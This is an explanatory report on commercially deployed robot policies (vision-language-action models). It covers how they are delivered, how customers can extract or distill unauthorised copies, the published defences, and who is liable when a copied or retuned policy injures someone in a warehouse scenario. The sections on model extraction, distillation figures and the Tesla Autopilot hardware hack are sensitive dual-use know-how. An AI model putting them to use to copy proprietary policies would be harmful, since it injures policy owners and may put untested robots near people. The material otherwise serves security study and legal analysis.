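# Misuse and Unauthorised Copying of Deployed Robot Policies, and Who Is Liable for the Harm

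## Robot policies and the people involved in deploying them

A robot policy is the trained model that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. Companies train these models at considerable expense and license them to other companies, which run them on warehouse arms, factory robots and humanoids. Once a customer runs a policy on its own hardware, the developer may be unable to monitor or limit its use, or to withdraw it. The customer may alter the policy, install it on machines the licence does not cover, or train a replacement from the original's recorded behaviour. If a robot running one of these policies injures somebody, a court has to work out which policy was running, who was responsible for the state it was in, and who pays.

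### From observation to movement

A policy runs in a loop. The robot gathers an observation (camera images, joint angles, perhaps a written instruction), the policy computes an action from it, such as a speed or turning force for each motor, and the robot carries the action out. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) reports an experiment in which a small wheeled robot called its policy about 1,000 times in 50 seconds of driving, or about twenty times a second.

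For policies that control continuous movement, Amir and colleagues give a standard form:

a = μ(o) + Σ(o)ε

Here o is the observation, a is the action, and μ(o) is the typical action for that observation. ε is a fresh random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and Σ(o) sets how much that draw affects the action. Suppose an arm is reaching for a box, and for one joint μ(o) is 0.40 radians per second and Σ(o) is 0.02. About 95 per cent of the commands to that joint will then fall between 0.36 and 0.44, and the policy will issue slightly different commands if it receives the same observation twice. This variation is useful in training because a robot can find better actions by trying small departures from its typical ones. Some policies keep the variation after deployment, while others are deterministic, meaning that the same observation always yields the same action.

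The newer general-purpose policies are mostly vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. A VLA usually produces an action chunk, a short series of commands that the robot carries out before it needs the next chunk. Here the randomness enters at the start. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model draws a set of random numbers and then, guided by the images and the instruction, reshapes them step by step into a chunk. This can be written a = F(z; o), where a is the chunk, z is the set of random numbers, and o is the images and instruction. The chunk is in effect a table with a row for each time step and a column for each channel of movement. A model may output 32 channels, but a single-arm robot uses only 7 and a two-armed robot 14, and the rest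 never reach a motor.

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on robots of this kind, divides the robot system into seven components: perception, planning, the policy, motion control, the hardware that executes the motion, the middleware that passes messages between components, and outside infrastructure such as cloud services. A VLA does the work of both the planning and policy components. Its output still passes through control software that adjusts each command to what the joints can physically do, and the policy's developer may have written none of that software.

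*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a Google DeepMind model card (a developer's short public description of a model), recommends placing several layers of safety measures around the policy. A separate reasoning model should check whether an instruction is safe, low-level controllers should handle collision avoidance and limit force, and the hardware should have its own safety mechanisms. An arm can therefore hit someone because the policy produced a bad movement, or because the policy was sound but the force limit was badly set.

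### Expensive to train, cheap to duplicate

The expense comes from data and computing. Liu and colleagues explain that a commercial provider typically starts from a general base model and adapts it with its own robot demonstrations and data from the customer's tasks. Collecting demonstrations is slow because somebody usually has to steer a real robot through the task repeatedly, but they can greatly improve performance. When Google DeepMind tested its on-device policy on the Dexmate, a robot new to the model, the success rate rose from 24.4 to 75.6 per cent as the developers supplied more hours of data per task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence raised $70 million in a seed round in March 2024, according to Sacra's investor research in *Physical Intelligence*. This gives only a rough sense of the sums involved, since a funding round pays for much besides training.

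The result of all this is a file of numbers, called weights. A policy with three billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up six gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Copying it takes minutes and leaves the original untouched, so nothing goes missing that would alert the owner.

The file can also be used on a different type of robot from the one it came on. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's on-device model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Someone who obtained a similarly adaptable policy could move it to different hardware for a small fraction of the original training cost.

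An imitation copy is a new policy trained on the recorded behaviour of an existing one. It costs more to make than an exact copy because the copier has to collect recordings and pay for computing, and the result may be less capable. But the copier saves the work of solving the task and producing demonstrations, which somebody else has already done.

### Who does what

Amir and colleagues distinguish between an owner who trains the policy, a user who puts it on a robot, and an auditor who later tries to determine which policy that robot is running. A commercial installation usually involves at least two more parties.

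The policy owner is the person or company that trained the policy or holds the rights to it. The deployer (called the "user" in the technical papers) runs the policy on a robot under its own authority. In a warehouse, the deployer is normally the business that operates the building, and it decides what the robot does each day and who may walk near it.

The robot maker builds the body and its basic control software, and is often a different company from the policy owner. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google makes the software but not the robots. Google's July 2026 model controlled a humanoid from Apptronik and a two-armed Franka platform. When such a machine goes wrong, there are at least two suppliers to investigate, and each has some reason to blame the other.

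An integrator often works between the suppliers and the deployer, combining robot, policy and workplace into a working system. The integrator picks the gripper, sets speed limits, decides where the fences go and tests the result. Policy owners have a commercial reason to leave this work to others. Physical Intelligence (2026) says it wants a position in robotics like that of a language-model provider, whose models other developers build into their own products.

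The auditor comes from outside the installation and may be a regulator, an accident investigator or a court-appointed expert. Amir and colleagues assume the auditor has only camera footage of the moving robot, while in Liu and colleagues' setting the owner is the auditor and has authorised access to the commands that reach the motors. Both groups rely on a watermark, a hidden signal that the owner placed in the policy's actions beforehand.

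One company can fill several of these roles. A large deployer may do its own integration, and a robot maker may train its own policies. A deployer that retrains a policy does some of the owner's work, whatever its role under the contract.

### Three forms of delivery

How much control an owner keeps depends first on where the weights are.

With a hosted service, robot policies stay on the owner's computers. Physical Intelligence opened one such service, the Pi API beta, on 13 October 2026. It describes the service as cloud-hosted inference for customers' own robots, with a waitlist for access. A developer uploads data from its robot and adapts a model on computers the company manages. According to Sacra, the robot then reaches the adapted model through a hosted gateway, and the developer uses the robot's failures to decide what data to collect next. The owner can refuse service to a customer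 at any time. The arrangement depends on the network, which rules it out for some sites.

A sealed package runs the policy on the customer's premises but keeps its weights hidden. The customer can send it observations and use the actions it returns. Liu and colleagues treat this as an ordinary commercial arrangement. They assume that the customer can often wrap the package in other software, forward its output or alter the commands afterwards, but cannot retrain the policy inside.

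Public examples are harder to identify than for hosted services. The closest is Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot without an internet connection. Google DeepMind released it in July 2026, only to a group of trusted testers. The model card does not indicate whether those testers can read the weights, so the product is a clear example of a policy that runs locally, but it is only an assumption that the weights are sealed.

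On 10 November 2026, Parada (2026) introduced Google's newer version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calling it the company's most capable VLA. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, also lists a lighter model for local hardware and invites interested companies to join a waitlist. Of the three models in the July release, Google put only the reasoning model on its general developer platform. That model plans tasks and talks to people but leaves the motor commands to a VLA. So in late 2026 neither Google nor Physical Intelligence was selling its newest policies to anyone who wanted them, and each could still choose its customers.

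The third form is open weights, which the owner publishes for anyone to download. Physical Intelligence released the weights and code of π0, its first general-purpose policy, in February 2025, and Nvidia has also openly released GR00T N1, a policy for humanoids. Anyone with a copy of an open policy can run it, retrain it and pass it on. A licence may forbid some of that, but the owner has no technical way to recall the files.

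The same company may release policies in more than one form. Physical Intelligence gave away π0 and now offers its latest models through the hosted service. Liu and colleagues similarly observe that research policies across the field are often open, while production policies are usually private derivatives of them. A deployer may therefore be running a closed product derived from a policy anyone can download, which complicates any later argument about where a suspicious policy came from.

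### Negligence, defects and strict liability

An injured person can usually seek compensation by two main routes, and the details differ from country to country.

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that a careful company in the same position would have acted differently, for instance by fencing off a robot arm.

Strict product liability makes the maker of a product liable for harm caused by a defect in it. A product is defective, roughly, if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The defect can be in a single unit, in the design that every unit shares, or in missing warnings or instructions. The claimant does not have to prove that the maker was careless, but must generally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

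Neither route depends on whether the deployer had a licence. Running an unlicensed copy wrongs the policy owner, who may sue over it. Whether it also wrongs a person the robot hits is a separate question, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from cases that raise both issues.

### A warehouse with ten arms

We can test these rules on an invented case. A firm runs a warehouse and has a licence to use a picking policy on ten robot arms. The policy came as a sealed package and runs on a computer in the building. One company trained the policy, another built the arms, and an integrator installed them, set their speed limits and marked the floor where people may stand. A delivery driver who works for a haulage company walks up to the packing bench for a signature. An arm swings out with a carton and breaks the driver's wrist. A security camera records the accident.

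The injury is the same in all four variants of the case. What changes is the policy on the arm:

- (A) The arm is one of the licensed ten, and the firm is using the policy as the licence and the instructions provide.
- (B) The arm is one of the licensed ten, but the firm has retuned the policy to move faster. It might have done so by training the weights further, if it found a way to read them, or by scaling up the commands after they leave the package.
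- (C) The firm has bought an eleventh arm and put an exact copy of the package on it, without a licence and without calling the integrator back.
- (D) The firm has recorded its licensed arms at work, camera images and commands together, and has trained an imitation copy on the recordings. That copy is driving the arm.

In these variants, a more serious breach of licence does not necessarily mean more physical danger. The policy in C has exactly the same weights as the one in A and would behave the same way on an identical arm in an identical position; any added danger comes from an installation that nobody checked. In B the firm has a licence for the arm, but the arm now moves at speeds that the owner and the integrator may never have tested. The policy in D contains none of the owner's weights, but it may have inherited the owner's mistakes if the recordings included them, and it may have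 added some of its own.

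## How a policy can leave its owner's control

The licence in the warehouse case covers ten arms. Whether the policy owner could notice an eleventh, or do anything about it, depends on how much control it kept when it delivered the policy. That control consists of four powers: seeing how a customer uses the policy, updating it, refusing a particular use, and withdrawing the policy.

### What the owner keeps after delivery

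A hosted service leaves the owner with all four powers, because the robot cannot move without a reply from the owner's computers. The owner can log every observation, refuse an instruction, or close an account. When it corrects a fault, every customer gets the corrected policy from their next request. But the owner sees only what the robot's sensors pick up. The images may show a carton and a bench without showing which building the arm is in or who is standing behind it. Customers also keep any recordings they made before their account was closed.

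An owner's control over a sealed package depends largely on whether the customer's site is online. If the robot works offline, as one running Google DeepMind's On-Device 2 can, the owner learns about its use only if the customer sends logs, and an update has no effect until somebody at the site installs it. The owner can still refuse some uses, but only through rules it wrote into the package before delivery, such as a list of blocked instructions. It can withdraw the policy if it gave the package an expiry date. Even at a connected site, reports on the robot's use travel over the customer's network. Gong and colleagues class telemetry, the automatic sending of operating data to a supplier, as outside infrastructure rather than part of the robot.

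Owners can partly make up for this by choosing their customers. When Google DeepMind (2025) released its first on-device model, it limited access to trusted testers, partly to learn how people used the model and how safe it was. That can work with a small group that has agreed to report back, but it is much harder with thousands of customers, some of whom want to hide how they use the model.

Letting customers adapt a policy weakens the owner's power to update it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device* describes the 2025 model as the first VLA that Google let outside developers fine-tune, meaning train further on their own data. If the owner later corrects a fault in the original policy, a developer that has fine-tuned it generally cannot install the new version without losing its own training, so it has to repeat the fine-tuning and test the result again. A customer whose robots are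 working well has a reason to delay the update.

An owner that publishes a policy's weights gives up all four powers over other people's copies. It can only publish a corrected version and recommend that people switch to it.

| Power | Hosted service | Sealed package | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| See use | Yes, as far as the robot's data show it | Only if the package or the customer reports back | No |
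| Update | Immediately, for every customer | When the customer installs the update | Only by publishing a new version |
| Refuse a use | Request by request | Through rules set before delivery | No |
| Withdraw | Yes | Through an expiry date or a licence check | No |

Some installations will combine a hosted planner with a policy on the deployer's own hardware. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes one such planner, Google's hosted reasoning model, which can coordinate several robots. The planner's owner may see which tasks the robot receives but not the motor commands. If the owner cut off the planner, the deployer would still have the policy.

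### Why a policy on the customer's machine is exposed

A processor needs the weights in a usable form to compute an action. A hosted service computes actions in the owner's building, while a sealed package computes them on a machine that the customer owns and can open. Owners can make copying harder in several ways, each of which protects something different.

Encryption makes the package unreadable without a key, which protects it in transit to the customer and in storage. A thief who takes only the disk gets nothing useful. But the machine has to decrypt the weights to run them, so it needs access to the key.

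A hardware-bound key deals with part of that problem. The chip maker gives each chip its own key and designs the chip not to release it. The policy owner then encrypts each package for one particular chip, so an ordinary copy will not run on another computer. In variant C of the warehouse case, this would stop the firm from duplicating the package on a second computer for the eleventh arm, but not from connecting that arm to the computer that already has a licence, because the key is tied to a computer and not an arm. To limit the number of arms, the owner would need a counter in the package. Some processors also keep their working memory encrypted while a program runs, which leaves fewer places where readable weights appear but makes the owner rely on the chip's security.

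An online licence check controls use of a policy but does little to keep it secret. The package contacts the owner's server at intervals and stops working if the server refuses permission, so the owner has some view of where it is running and can withdraw it. The owner also has to decide what happens when the package cannot reach the server. If it stops, a network fault can shut down a warehouse, but if it keeps running, a customer can go on using it by staying offline. A grace period of some days is a compromise. The check does not help once somebody has the weights in readable form, since that person can run them in other software that never contacts the server.

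Tesla's Autopilot computer shows how such protections can fail. Like a robot with a sealed package, the car runs learned models on hardware in the customer's possession. In December 2023 a team presented its work on the computer at 37C3, a congress of the German hackers' association CCC. Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data* names them as Christian Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel and Hans-Niklas Jacob, doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin, and puts the cost of their tools at about €600. They reported that they could extract arbitrary code and user data. SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* reports that they also recovered a video, with location coordinates, that the car's previous owner had deleted.

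The fuller copy of their abstract on Calendify, an events site, also lists a key unique to that computer, which identified it to Tesla's servers. In earlier work presented the same year, the researchers had modified Tesla's entertainment computer and temporarily activated features that customers normally pay for. The abstract describes the security they overcame as protecting Tesla's code and machine-learning models from competitors, but it does not list the driving models among the things they took.

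Losing the key can also make the owner's records of who is running what unreliable. If a server recognises a machine by its key alone, it can't distinguish that machine from another with the same key. The researchers also complained that Tesla's protections kept outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help investigate a crash. An owner that protects a package more strongly may therefore make an accident harder to explain.

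### Learning a policy from its behaviour

A customer who cannot read the weights can still record a sealed package's inputs and outputs, because both pass through equipment that the customer controls. This requires no attack on the chip and is possible whatever the licence terms. The firm in variant D made its imitation copy this way.

The basic training method is behaviour cloning. The original policy is the teacher and the new one is the student. The copier collects n recorded observations o₁ to oₙ with the teacher's actions a₁ to aₙ, then adjusts the student's weights θ to make this average as small as possible:

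L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here π_θ(oᵢ) is the student's action for observation i, and the bars denote its distance from the teacher's action. If the teacher turned a joint at 0.40 radians per second and the student would turn it at 0.43, the squared error for that joint is 0.0009. Real systems often use other measures of distance for the same purpose. Averaging over many recordings tends to cancel the teacher's random variation. This is one reason a watermark in that variation may not survive copying, as Liu and colleagues found with theirs.

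A low average error does not guarantee that the robot will work. The formula measures errors on observations from the teacher's runs, but the observations a student receives in use depend partly on its own earlier actions. If a student makes 600 decisions during one pick, with a noticeable slip in one decision out of 1,000, about 45 per cent of picks will contain at least one slip. After a slip, the gripper is in a position that few recordings cover, so the next action is more likely to be wrong. If an initial error of one millimetre grew by 1 per cent at every decision, it would reach 2.7 millimetres after 100 decisions and about 39 centimetres after 600.

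*Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation* (Shi, Zhang and Lu, 2026) warns that a student policy can predict recorded actions very accurately and still fail completely once it controls the robot. A copier therefore has to test the copy on a moving arm, which takes time and can be dangerous.

Action chunks reduce the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that a student choosing one action at a time can become unstable even when the teacher is stable and the machine settles by itself after a disturbance. On such a machine, the student's errors stay limited however long the run lasts if it commits to long enough chunks of actions, which can still be fairly short.

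Chunking gives a student fewer decisions to make, and so fewer chances to go wrong, but that cannot be the whole reason it helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares it with a "delayed" student, which makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an older observation, and finds that the delayed student does about as well. The paper's theory attributes the gain to predicting the teacher's actions from past states. For a run of H steps and chunks of k actions, the worst-case error grows like (k+1)^(H/k). With H = 100, that expression is about 10³⁰ for single actions and 2,601 for chunks of 50. These are worst cases for smooth, predictable motion and are a poor guide to how far a real arm will drift, but they show why chunk length matters so much. Most VLAs already produce chunks, so anyone who records one gets suitable training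 material with no extra work.

### From game controllers to a proof

Security researchers were studying this kind of copying before VLAs existed. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, trained replicas of policies that balance a pole on a simulated cart, using 1,000 to 5,000 observations. They used the replicas to plan attacks on the originals. Small changes to the input that confused a replica often confused the original too. With one type of policy, such changes succeeded about 175 times per 500-step run when the replica was trained on 5,000 observations, but only about 3 times when it was trained on 1,000. The replicas were useful to an attacker even though they had not finished learning to balance the pole. However, the attacker in the experiment could see the reward, the score that the original policy had learned to maximise, which a customer usually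 could not.

In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) assumed that the copier could operate the policy and see its observations and actions, but knew nothing of its structure, weights or training method. They distinguished accuracy extraction, which produces a copy that does the job as well as the original, from fidelity extraction, which produces one that behaves the same way, including when the original is wrong. They defined a copy as successful if its expected total reward differed from the original's by at most δ and the expected distance between the two policies' actions was at most ξ.

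The theorem shows that a copier with a good enough imitation learning method can use it to steal policies. In the proof, the copier collects the target's actions in a range of situations, trains an imitator on them, and repeats both steps until the result is satisfactory. The theorem requires that the copier search the same class of policies that contains the original, and that the reward at stake in the actions where the copy differs be less than δ. A third condition relates ξ to the error that the imitation method guarantees.

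The result is useful mainly because it means that any advance in teaching robots by demonstration is also an advance in copying them. It assumes that the copier already has an imitation method that works, so it does not show that imitation is easy. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to guess from a policy's behaviour which family of algorithms had produced it, then used an imitation method suited to that family. They report copies with up to 100 per cent of the original's performance and 97 per cent fidelity.

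*Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) describes an attack meant to produce a copy whose action is within a chosen distance ψ of the original's in every possible state, including states the copier has never observed. Recordings of the original's behaviour alone cannot guarantee this, because two policies can agree on every recorded state and differ elsewhere. The paper therefore assumes that the attacker also knows roughly what the reward is and how the machine responds to commands. The attacker uses this knowledge to list candidate policies that training could have produced, then uses the recordings to narrow the list.

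The first step samples weights on a grid. Even with ten values for each weight, a controller with 20 weights would have 10²⁰ combinations, so the method as described cannot scale to a VLA with billions of weights. In practice, someone copying a VLA has to rely on recordings, and may get a copy that closely matches the original in ordinary work but behaves quite differently in a situation nobody recorded. In variant D, a delivery driver at the packing bench could easily be such a situation.

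### How much data a good copy needs

Recent distillation research gives better figures for modern policies. Its aim was to make robot policies smaller or cheaper to train, and it used the teacher policies with permission, but an unauthorised copier could use much the same methods.

*TILDE* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used π0.5, a general-purpose policy from Physical Intelligence, as the teacher for a student policy that had the same design but had never trained on large collections of robot actions. Both learned three tasks on real robot arms from human demonstrations, 200 for folding a dishcloth and 100 for each of the other two. The student then attempted the tasks while a separate model tracked its progress. When the student got stuck, the teacher took over and finished the task, and the student learned from those recoveries. The scores below are out of 100 and include partial credit.

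| How the student learned | Folding a dishcloth | Picking up pens | Boxing a drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations alone | 20.8 | 37.0 | 16.7 |
| With the teacher's actions on the same recordings | 27.8 | 45.4 | 26.7 |
| With 30 recovery runs as well | 63.9 | 80.6 | 69.2 |
| With 90 recovery runs as well | 77.8 | 86.1 | 75.0 |
| Teacher, for comparison | 87.5 | 87.0 | 79.2 |

Recordings of smooth, successful work were poor material for copying. Adding thirty human demonstrations helped much less than adding thirty recoveries, giving 29.2, 54.6 and 48.3. The recoveries were also quick to collect, with each usable run taking 20 to 49 seconds on average, depending on the task. At that rate, 90 runs take about 30 to 75 minutes, excluding setup and training.

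This method needs the teacher to be running during the student's attempts. An owner that hosts the policy can stop the copying by closing the customer's account, if it notices. An owner that supplies the policy as an offline package may never find out, and the customer can query the teacher as often as it likes. The warehouse firm, with ten working arms and a package on its premises, is therefore in a good position to make a copy.

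Shi and colleagues got good results without live corrections, but only in simulation. They trained a student policy with 158 million weights on successful runs from OpenVLA, a policy with seven billion. Another model wrote short descriptions of what the arm was doing in each image, which the student used only during training. The student succeeded in 73.8 per cent of trials, compared with 74.0 per cent for OpenVLA and 66.7 per cent for a student trained without the descriptions. Training took about 22 hours on one graphics processor, and describing the 81,000 images in a set of tasks cost around $7.

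The figures from real arms are probably a better guide for a warehouse. Lu and colleagues found that policies with and without large-scale robot training scored similarly on simple simulated tasks but differed on long tasks, in altered surroundings and on real hardware. The student's size also affects its performance. When they trained a student about a quarter of the teacher's size, it scored 77.8 with the pens but only 40.3 with the dishcloth.

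A copy may also lack some of the original's faults. In one run that Shi and colleagues examined, the teacher momentarily reversed its open-or-close command to the gripper 27 times, while the student, given the same images, did so once. An investigator therefore cannot assume that an imitation copy has the original's defects, or that a defect in the copy came from the original.

Amir and colleagues doubt that distillation is always worthwhile. The most valuable policies learned from large and varied private datasets, often from several kinds of robot. A customer with a handful of machines, or with rate-limited access to an online service, may be unable to collect enough data to reproduce them, and the copy will usually perform worse. The argument is strong when the aim is to copy everything a general-purpose policy can do, but weaker for a firm that wants only to pick cartons, since it can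 record that task on its own arms in its own building.

### Making recordings poor training data

An owner that cannot stop customers from recording a policy can try to make the recordings less useful. The published defences protect against only some kinds of copying, and several have drawbacks for honest users.

*Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) replaces one policy with several. The system picks one at random at the start of each run and uses it throughout. Each policy reaches the goal, but by a different and somewhat odd route. Recordings of the runs do not reveal which policy was in use, so a simple clone learns a blend of them and may, in effect, switch between routes at every step. Training maximises the group's reward minus a multiple of the reward that a clone would earn.

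They tested a protected pair of policies on a ten-by-ten grid where each step loses one point. The best possible policy scored −9 on average, the protected pair −15.27, and a clone trained on a million recorded steps −45.18. The clone therefore took about five times as many steps as the best policy, but the legitimate user also took roughly 70 per cent more steps than necessary, and a warehouse is unlikely to accept an arm that much slower. The experiment covers only plain behaviour cloning, and a clone that keeps a record of its earlier actions might be able to identify which route it is on. A grid with five possible moves is also much simpler than a robot arm. Behzadan and Hsu had suggested a simpler defence, choosing at random among actions that are nearly as good as the best one, but did not test it.

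*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for hosted services that aims not to affect honest users. It targets copiers who spread requests over many accounts to avoid attention. The paper notes that Anthropic has reported such campaigns against its language models. The service groups requests by meaning and counts each account's requests in each group. It derives the random numbers for each answer from the group and the count. A single account always gets fresh random numbers, so its user notices no change. But the fifth request in a group gets the same random numbers on every account, so a copier with fifty accounts collects many near-duplicate answers.

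In the simplest version, the student's error on new cases shrinks in proportion to 1/√T with the defence and 1/√(KT) without it, where T is the number of requests per account and K is the number of accounts. With fifty accounts, these rates differ by a factor of about seven. In the full version, the defence loses most of its benefit if the copier's requests fall into as many groups as the copier has accounts.

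The tests used language and image models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one student scored 43.6 per cent before copying, 73.4 after copying an unprotected teacher and 62.7 after copying a protected one, so the defence still left the copier with almost two-thirds of the improvement. The image results depended heavily on how consistently the service matched similar requests. On a measure where lower is better, the student scored 8.50 without the defence and 29.8 with the full version, but 9.20 when the researchers made both the matching and the shared randomness partial.

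These experiments did not test the scheme on robot policies. VLAs turn random numbers into actions in a similar way, so an owner could in principle adapt the scheme to a hosted VLA. It would not work on a deterministic policy, which uses no random numbers. It also would not hinder a firm that records ten arms through a single account, because each account's answers stay as varied as before. Diao and colleagues expect ordinary monitoring to catch a single account that makes too many requests, but that may be harder in robotics, where a robot in legitimate use sends requests all day.

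Another approach alters the images in a set of demonstrations. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) describes a method for owners who want to let others use published demonstrations to test existing policies, but not to train new ones. The method adds a faint pattern to each image that encodes the corresponding action, changing no colour value by more than 4 on a scale of 255. A new policy trained on these images learns to read the pattern instead of the scene, and fails on ordinary camera images, which lack the pattern. Existing policies are barely affected, because the method puts the patterns where those policies respond least.

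Protecting the data cut students' success on three sets of simulated tasks from between 74 and 85 per cent to at most 7 per cent. On a real two-armed robot, students trained on clean data succeeded in 90 per cent of cup handovers and 60 per cent of dish-washing trials, while those trained on protected data failed every time. Protection was weaker on another simulated benchmark, Meta-World, where success fell only from 62.6 to 33.4 per cent. Reducing the number of colour levels before training also weakened the protection, raising success on one task set back to 30 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for clean data.

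The main limitation for the warehouse is that the method protects images the owner releases. In variant D, the firm's own cameras take the pictures, so the owner cannot add a pattern to them. A sealed package could alter the actions it returns, but those actions also move the arm, so any distortion large enough to spoil the recordings may also spoil the arm's work.

Protected data can be hazardous. In the experiments, a student's error part-way through training was 0.031 on protected images and 0.785 on clean ones. A developer who did not know about the protection and tested only on images from the same release would see the low error, and could then put a dangerously unreliable policy on a robot. The paper recommends that owners label protected data and that developers test on clean demonstrations before deployment.

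### Missed fixes and untested bodies

A copy does not change when the owner corrects the original. If the owner of the picking policy finds that the arm sometimes swings too wide when a carton is wet and issues a correction, the ten licensed arms receive it when the firm installs the update. The eleventh arm in variant C is not in the owner's records, so the owner has no reason to warn anyone about it. If the firm hears of the update anyway, it may be unable to install it on an unlicensed copy, or may not try because a licence check would reveal the copy.

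An imitation copy cannot use an update to the owner's weights, because its own weights, and perhaps its structure, are different. The firm in variant D would first have to know that the fault existed and that its copy shared it. It would then have to record the corrected original doing the relevant work and retrain its copy on the recordings. The legal consequences of a missing update depend on who was responsible for the policy and what they knew.

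A copy can also end up on a robot that nobody tested it on. Scores that gmagazine reproduces from Google's model card show how badly a policy can do on an unfamiliar robot. On the SO101, an arm introduced only in the last stage of Gemini Robotics On-Device 2's training, the success rate was 6.7 per cent at the start of the data comparison and 53.3 per cent at the end. Most such failures are probably harmless, such as a gripper closing on air, but the arm is still making movements that do not fit what is in front of it.

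Even a small difference between bodies can matter. If the firm mounts the camera on the eleventh arm ten centimetres lower than on the others, the same weights will receive images from a viewpoint that may be missing from the training data. In 2025, Google DeepMind recommended evaluating the complete system for safety and deliberately looking for weaknesses at every level. Nobody did that for the eleventh arm, and its speed limit may still be the factory setting.

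## When a copy or a use is unauthorised

A copy or use of a robot policy is unauthorised when somebody has a legal right to forbid it and has not given permission. That right can come from the licence contract, trade secret law, copyright, a patent, or the rules against breaking technical locks. In variant C, the eleventh arm is unauthorised because the firm's licence covers only ten. Other cases are less clear. These rights bind different people, so a deployer may be allowed to do something under one but not under another.

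### Where the right to forbid comes from

A licence contract can forbid almost anything the parties agree on, such as running the policy on an eleventh arm, retuning it, or training another policy on its output. It binds only those who accepted it. If the warehouse firm gave its copy to a neighbour, the owner could sue the firm for breach but would need another ground for suing the neighbour. A contract can cover weights with little difficulty because the parties can define "model" however they like. Disputes are more likely to be about wording. For example, a limit of ten "installations" might not count an eleventh arm that shares a computer with a licensed one.

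Trade secret law protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, gives this test for the EU, and the US federal test is similar. The law forbids acquiring, using or disclosing the secret improperly. It can apply to people who never signed an agreement if they knew, or should have known, that somebody obtained the secret improperly. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article by the US litigator Sarah Tishler, argues that private weights easily meet the US test, but that it is much less clear whether a model's outputs do. An owner that publishes its weights, as Physical Intelligence did with π0, can no longer claim them as a trade secret.

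Copyright forbids unauthorised copying of a protected work, even if the copier never accepted a licence. It covers the software that programmers wrote to run the policy. It is less clear whether it covers the weights, because training software computed them and US copyright requires a human author. An owner can argue that people designed the training and chose the demonstrations, but the law has not settled whether that is enough. This uncertainty may not help the firm in variant C, which copied the whole package, including the code. The firm in variant D copied neither the code nor the weights.

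A patent gives its holder exclusive rights in an invention for up to twenty years, in return for publishing how it works. It applies to everyone in the countries where it is in force, even someone who arrived at the same invention independently. Patents are better suited to grippers, control methods and training methods than to a particular file of weights. An imitation copy could infringe a patent on a control method, but the patent owner would have to show that the copy uses that method, and the copy may work quite differently inside from the original.

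Finally, US law forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and EU law has similar rules. Extracting decrypted weights from a sealed package is an example. If weights are not protected by copyright, the owner may have to argue that the same measure also protects the code around them. Recording camera images and motor commands outside the package does not bypass any such measure, so these rules probably do not apply to variant D.

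### Reverse engineering in the EU and the United States

Reverse engineering means learning how a product works by examining it. Trade secret law in the United States and Europe generally allows this, but the effect of a licence may differ between the two.

Chapter II of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*, allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is available to the public. They may do the same with a product lawfully in their possession if they are under no "legally valid duty" to limit what they learn. The warehouse firm received its package under a private licence, so a clause against reverse engineering could remove the firm's protection under this rule.

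Such a clause is not always valid, because EU software law lets a lawful user observe and test a program in normal use to work out the ideas behind it, and a contract cannot take that right away. The EU Court of Justice applied this rule in *SAS Institute v World Programming* in 2012. It is unsettled whether weights count as a computer program for this purpose, and whether training a student policy counts as working out ideas.

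US federal law lists reverse engineering as a proper way to acquire a trade secret. Beck Reed Riden's article treats it as an open question whether reverse engineering becomes improper when it breaks a service's terms. On one view, a customer who pays for access and studies the model's answers is like someone who buys a machine and takes it apart. On the other, the owner of a hosted model deliberately keeps the model and sells only its answers. A sealed package falls between the two, since the customer has the product on its premises but the owner has hidden its contents.

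The closest US precedent that Tishler discusses is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote, because the site's owner had implicitly allowed only as many quotes as a human could gather. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation.

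That reasoning fits variant D less well than it fits a copier who feeds a package millions of artificial images overnight. At twenty commands a second, an arm issues 72,000 commands an hour in its ordinary work, and the owner licensed the policy for that work. The firm gathered data faster than any person could, but by running the arms as the owner expected.

### The EU right to a robot's data

A deployer in the EU may also have a right to some of the data. The Data Act gives users access to the data their connected products generate. It applies from 12 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 Questions About the EU Data Act*. An industrial arm that records and transmits data about its operation would normally be a connected product, and the warehouse firm, as its owner, would be the user.

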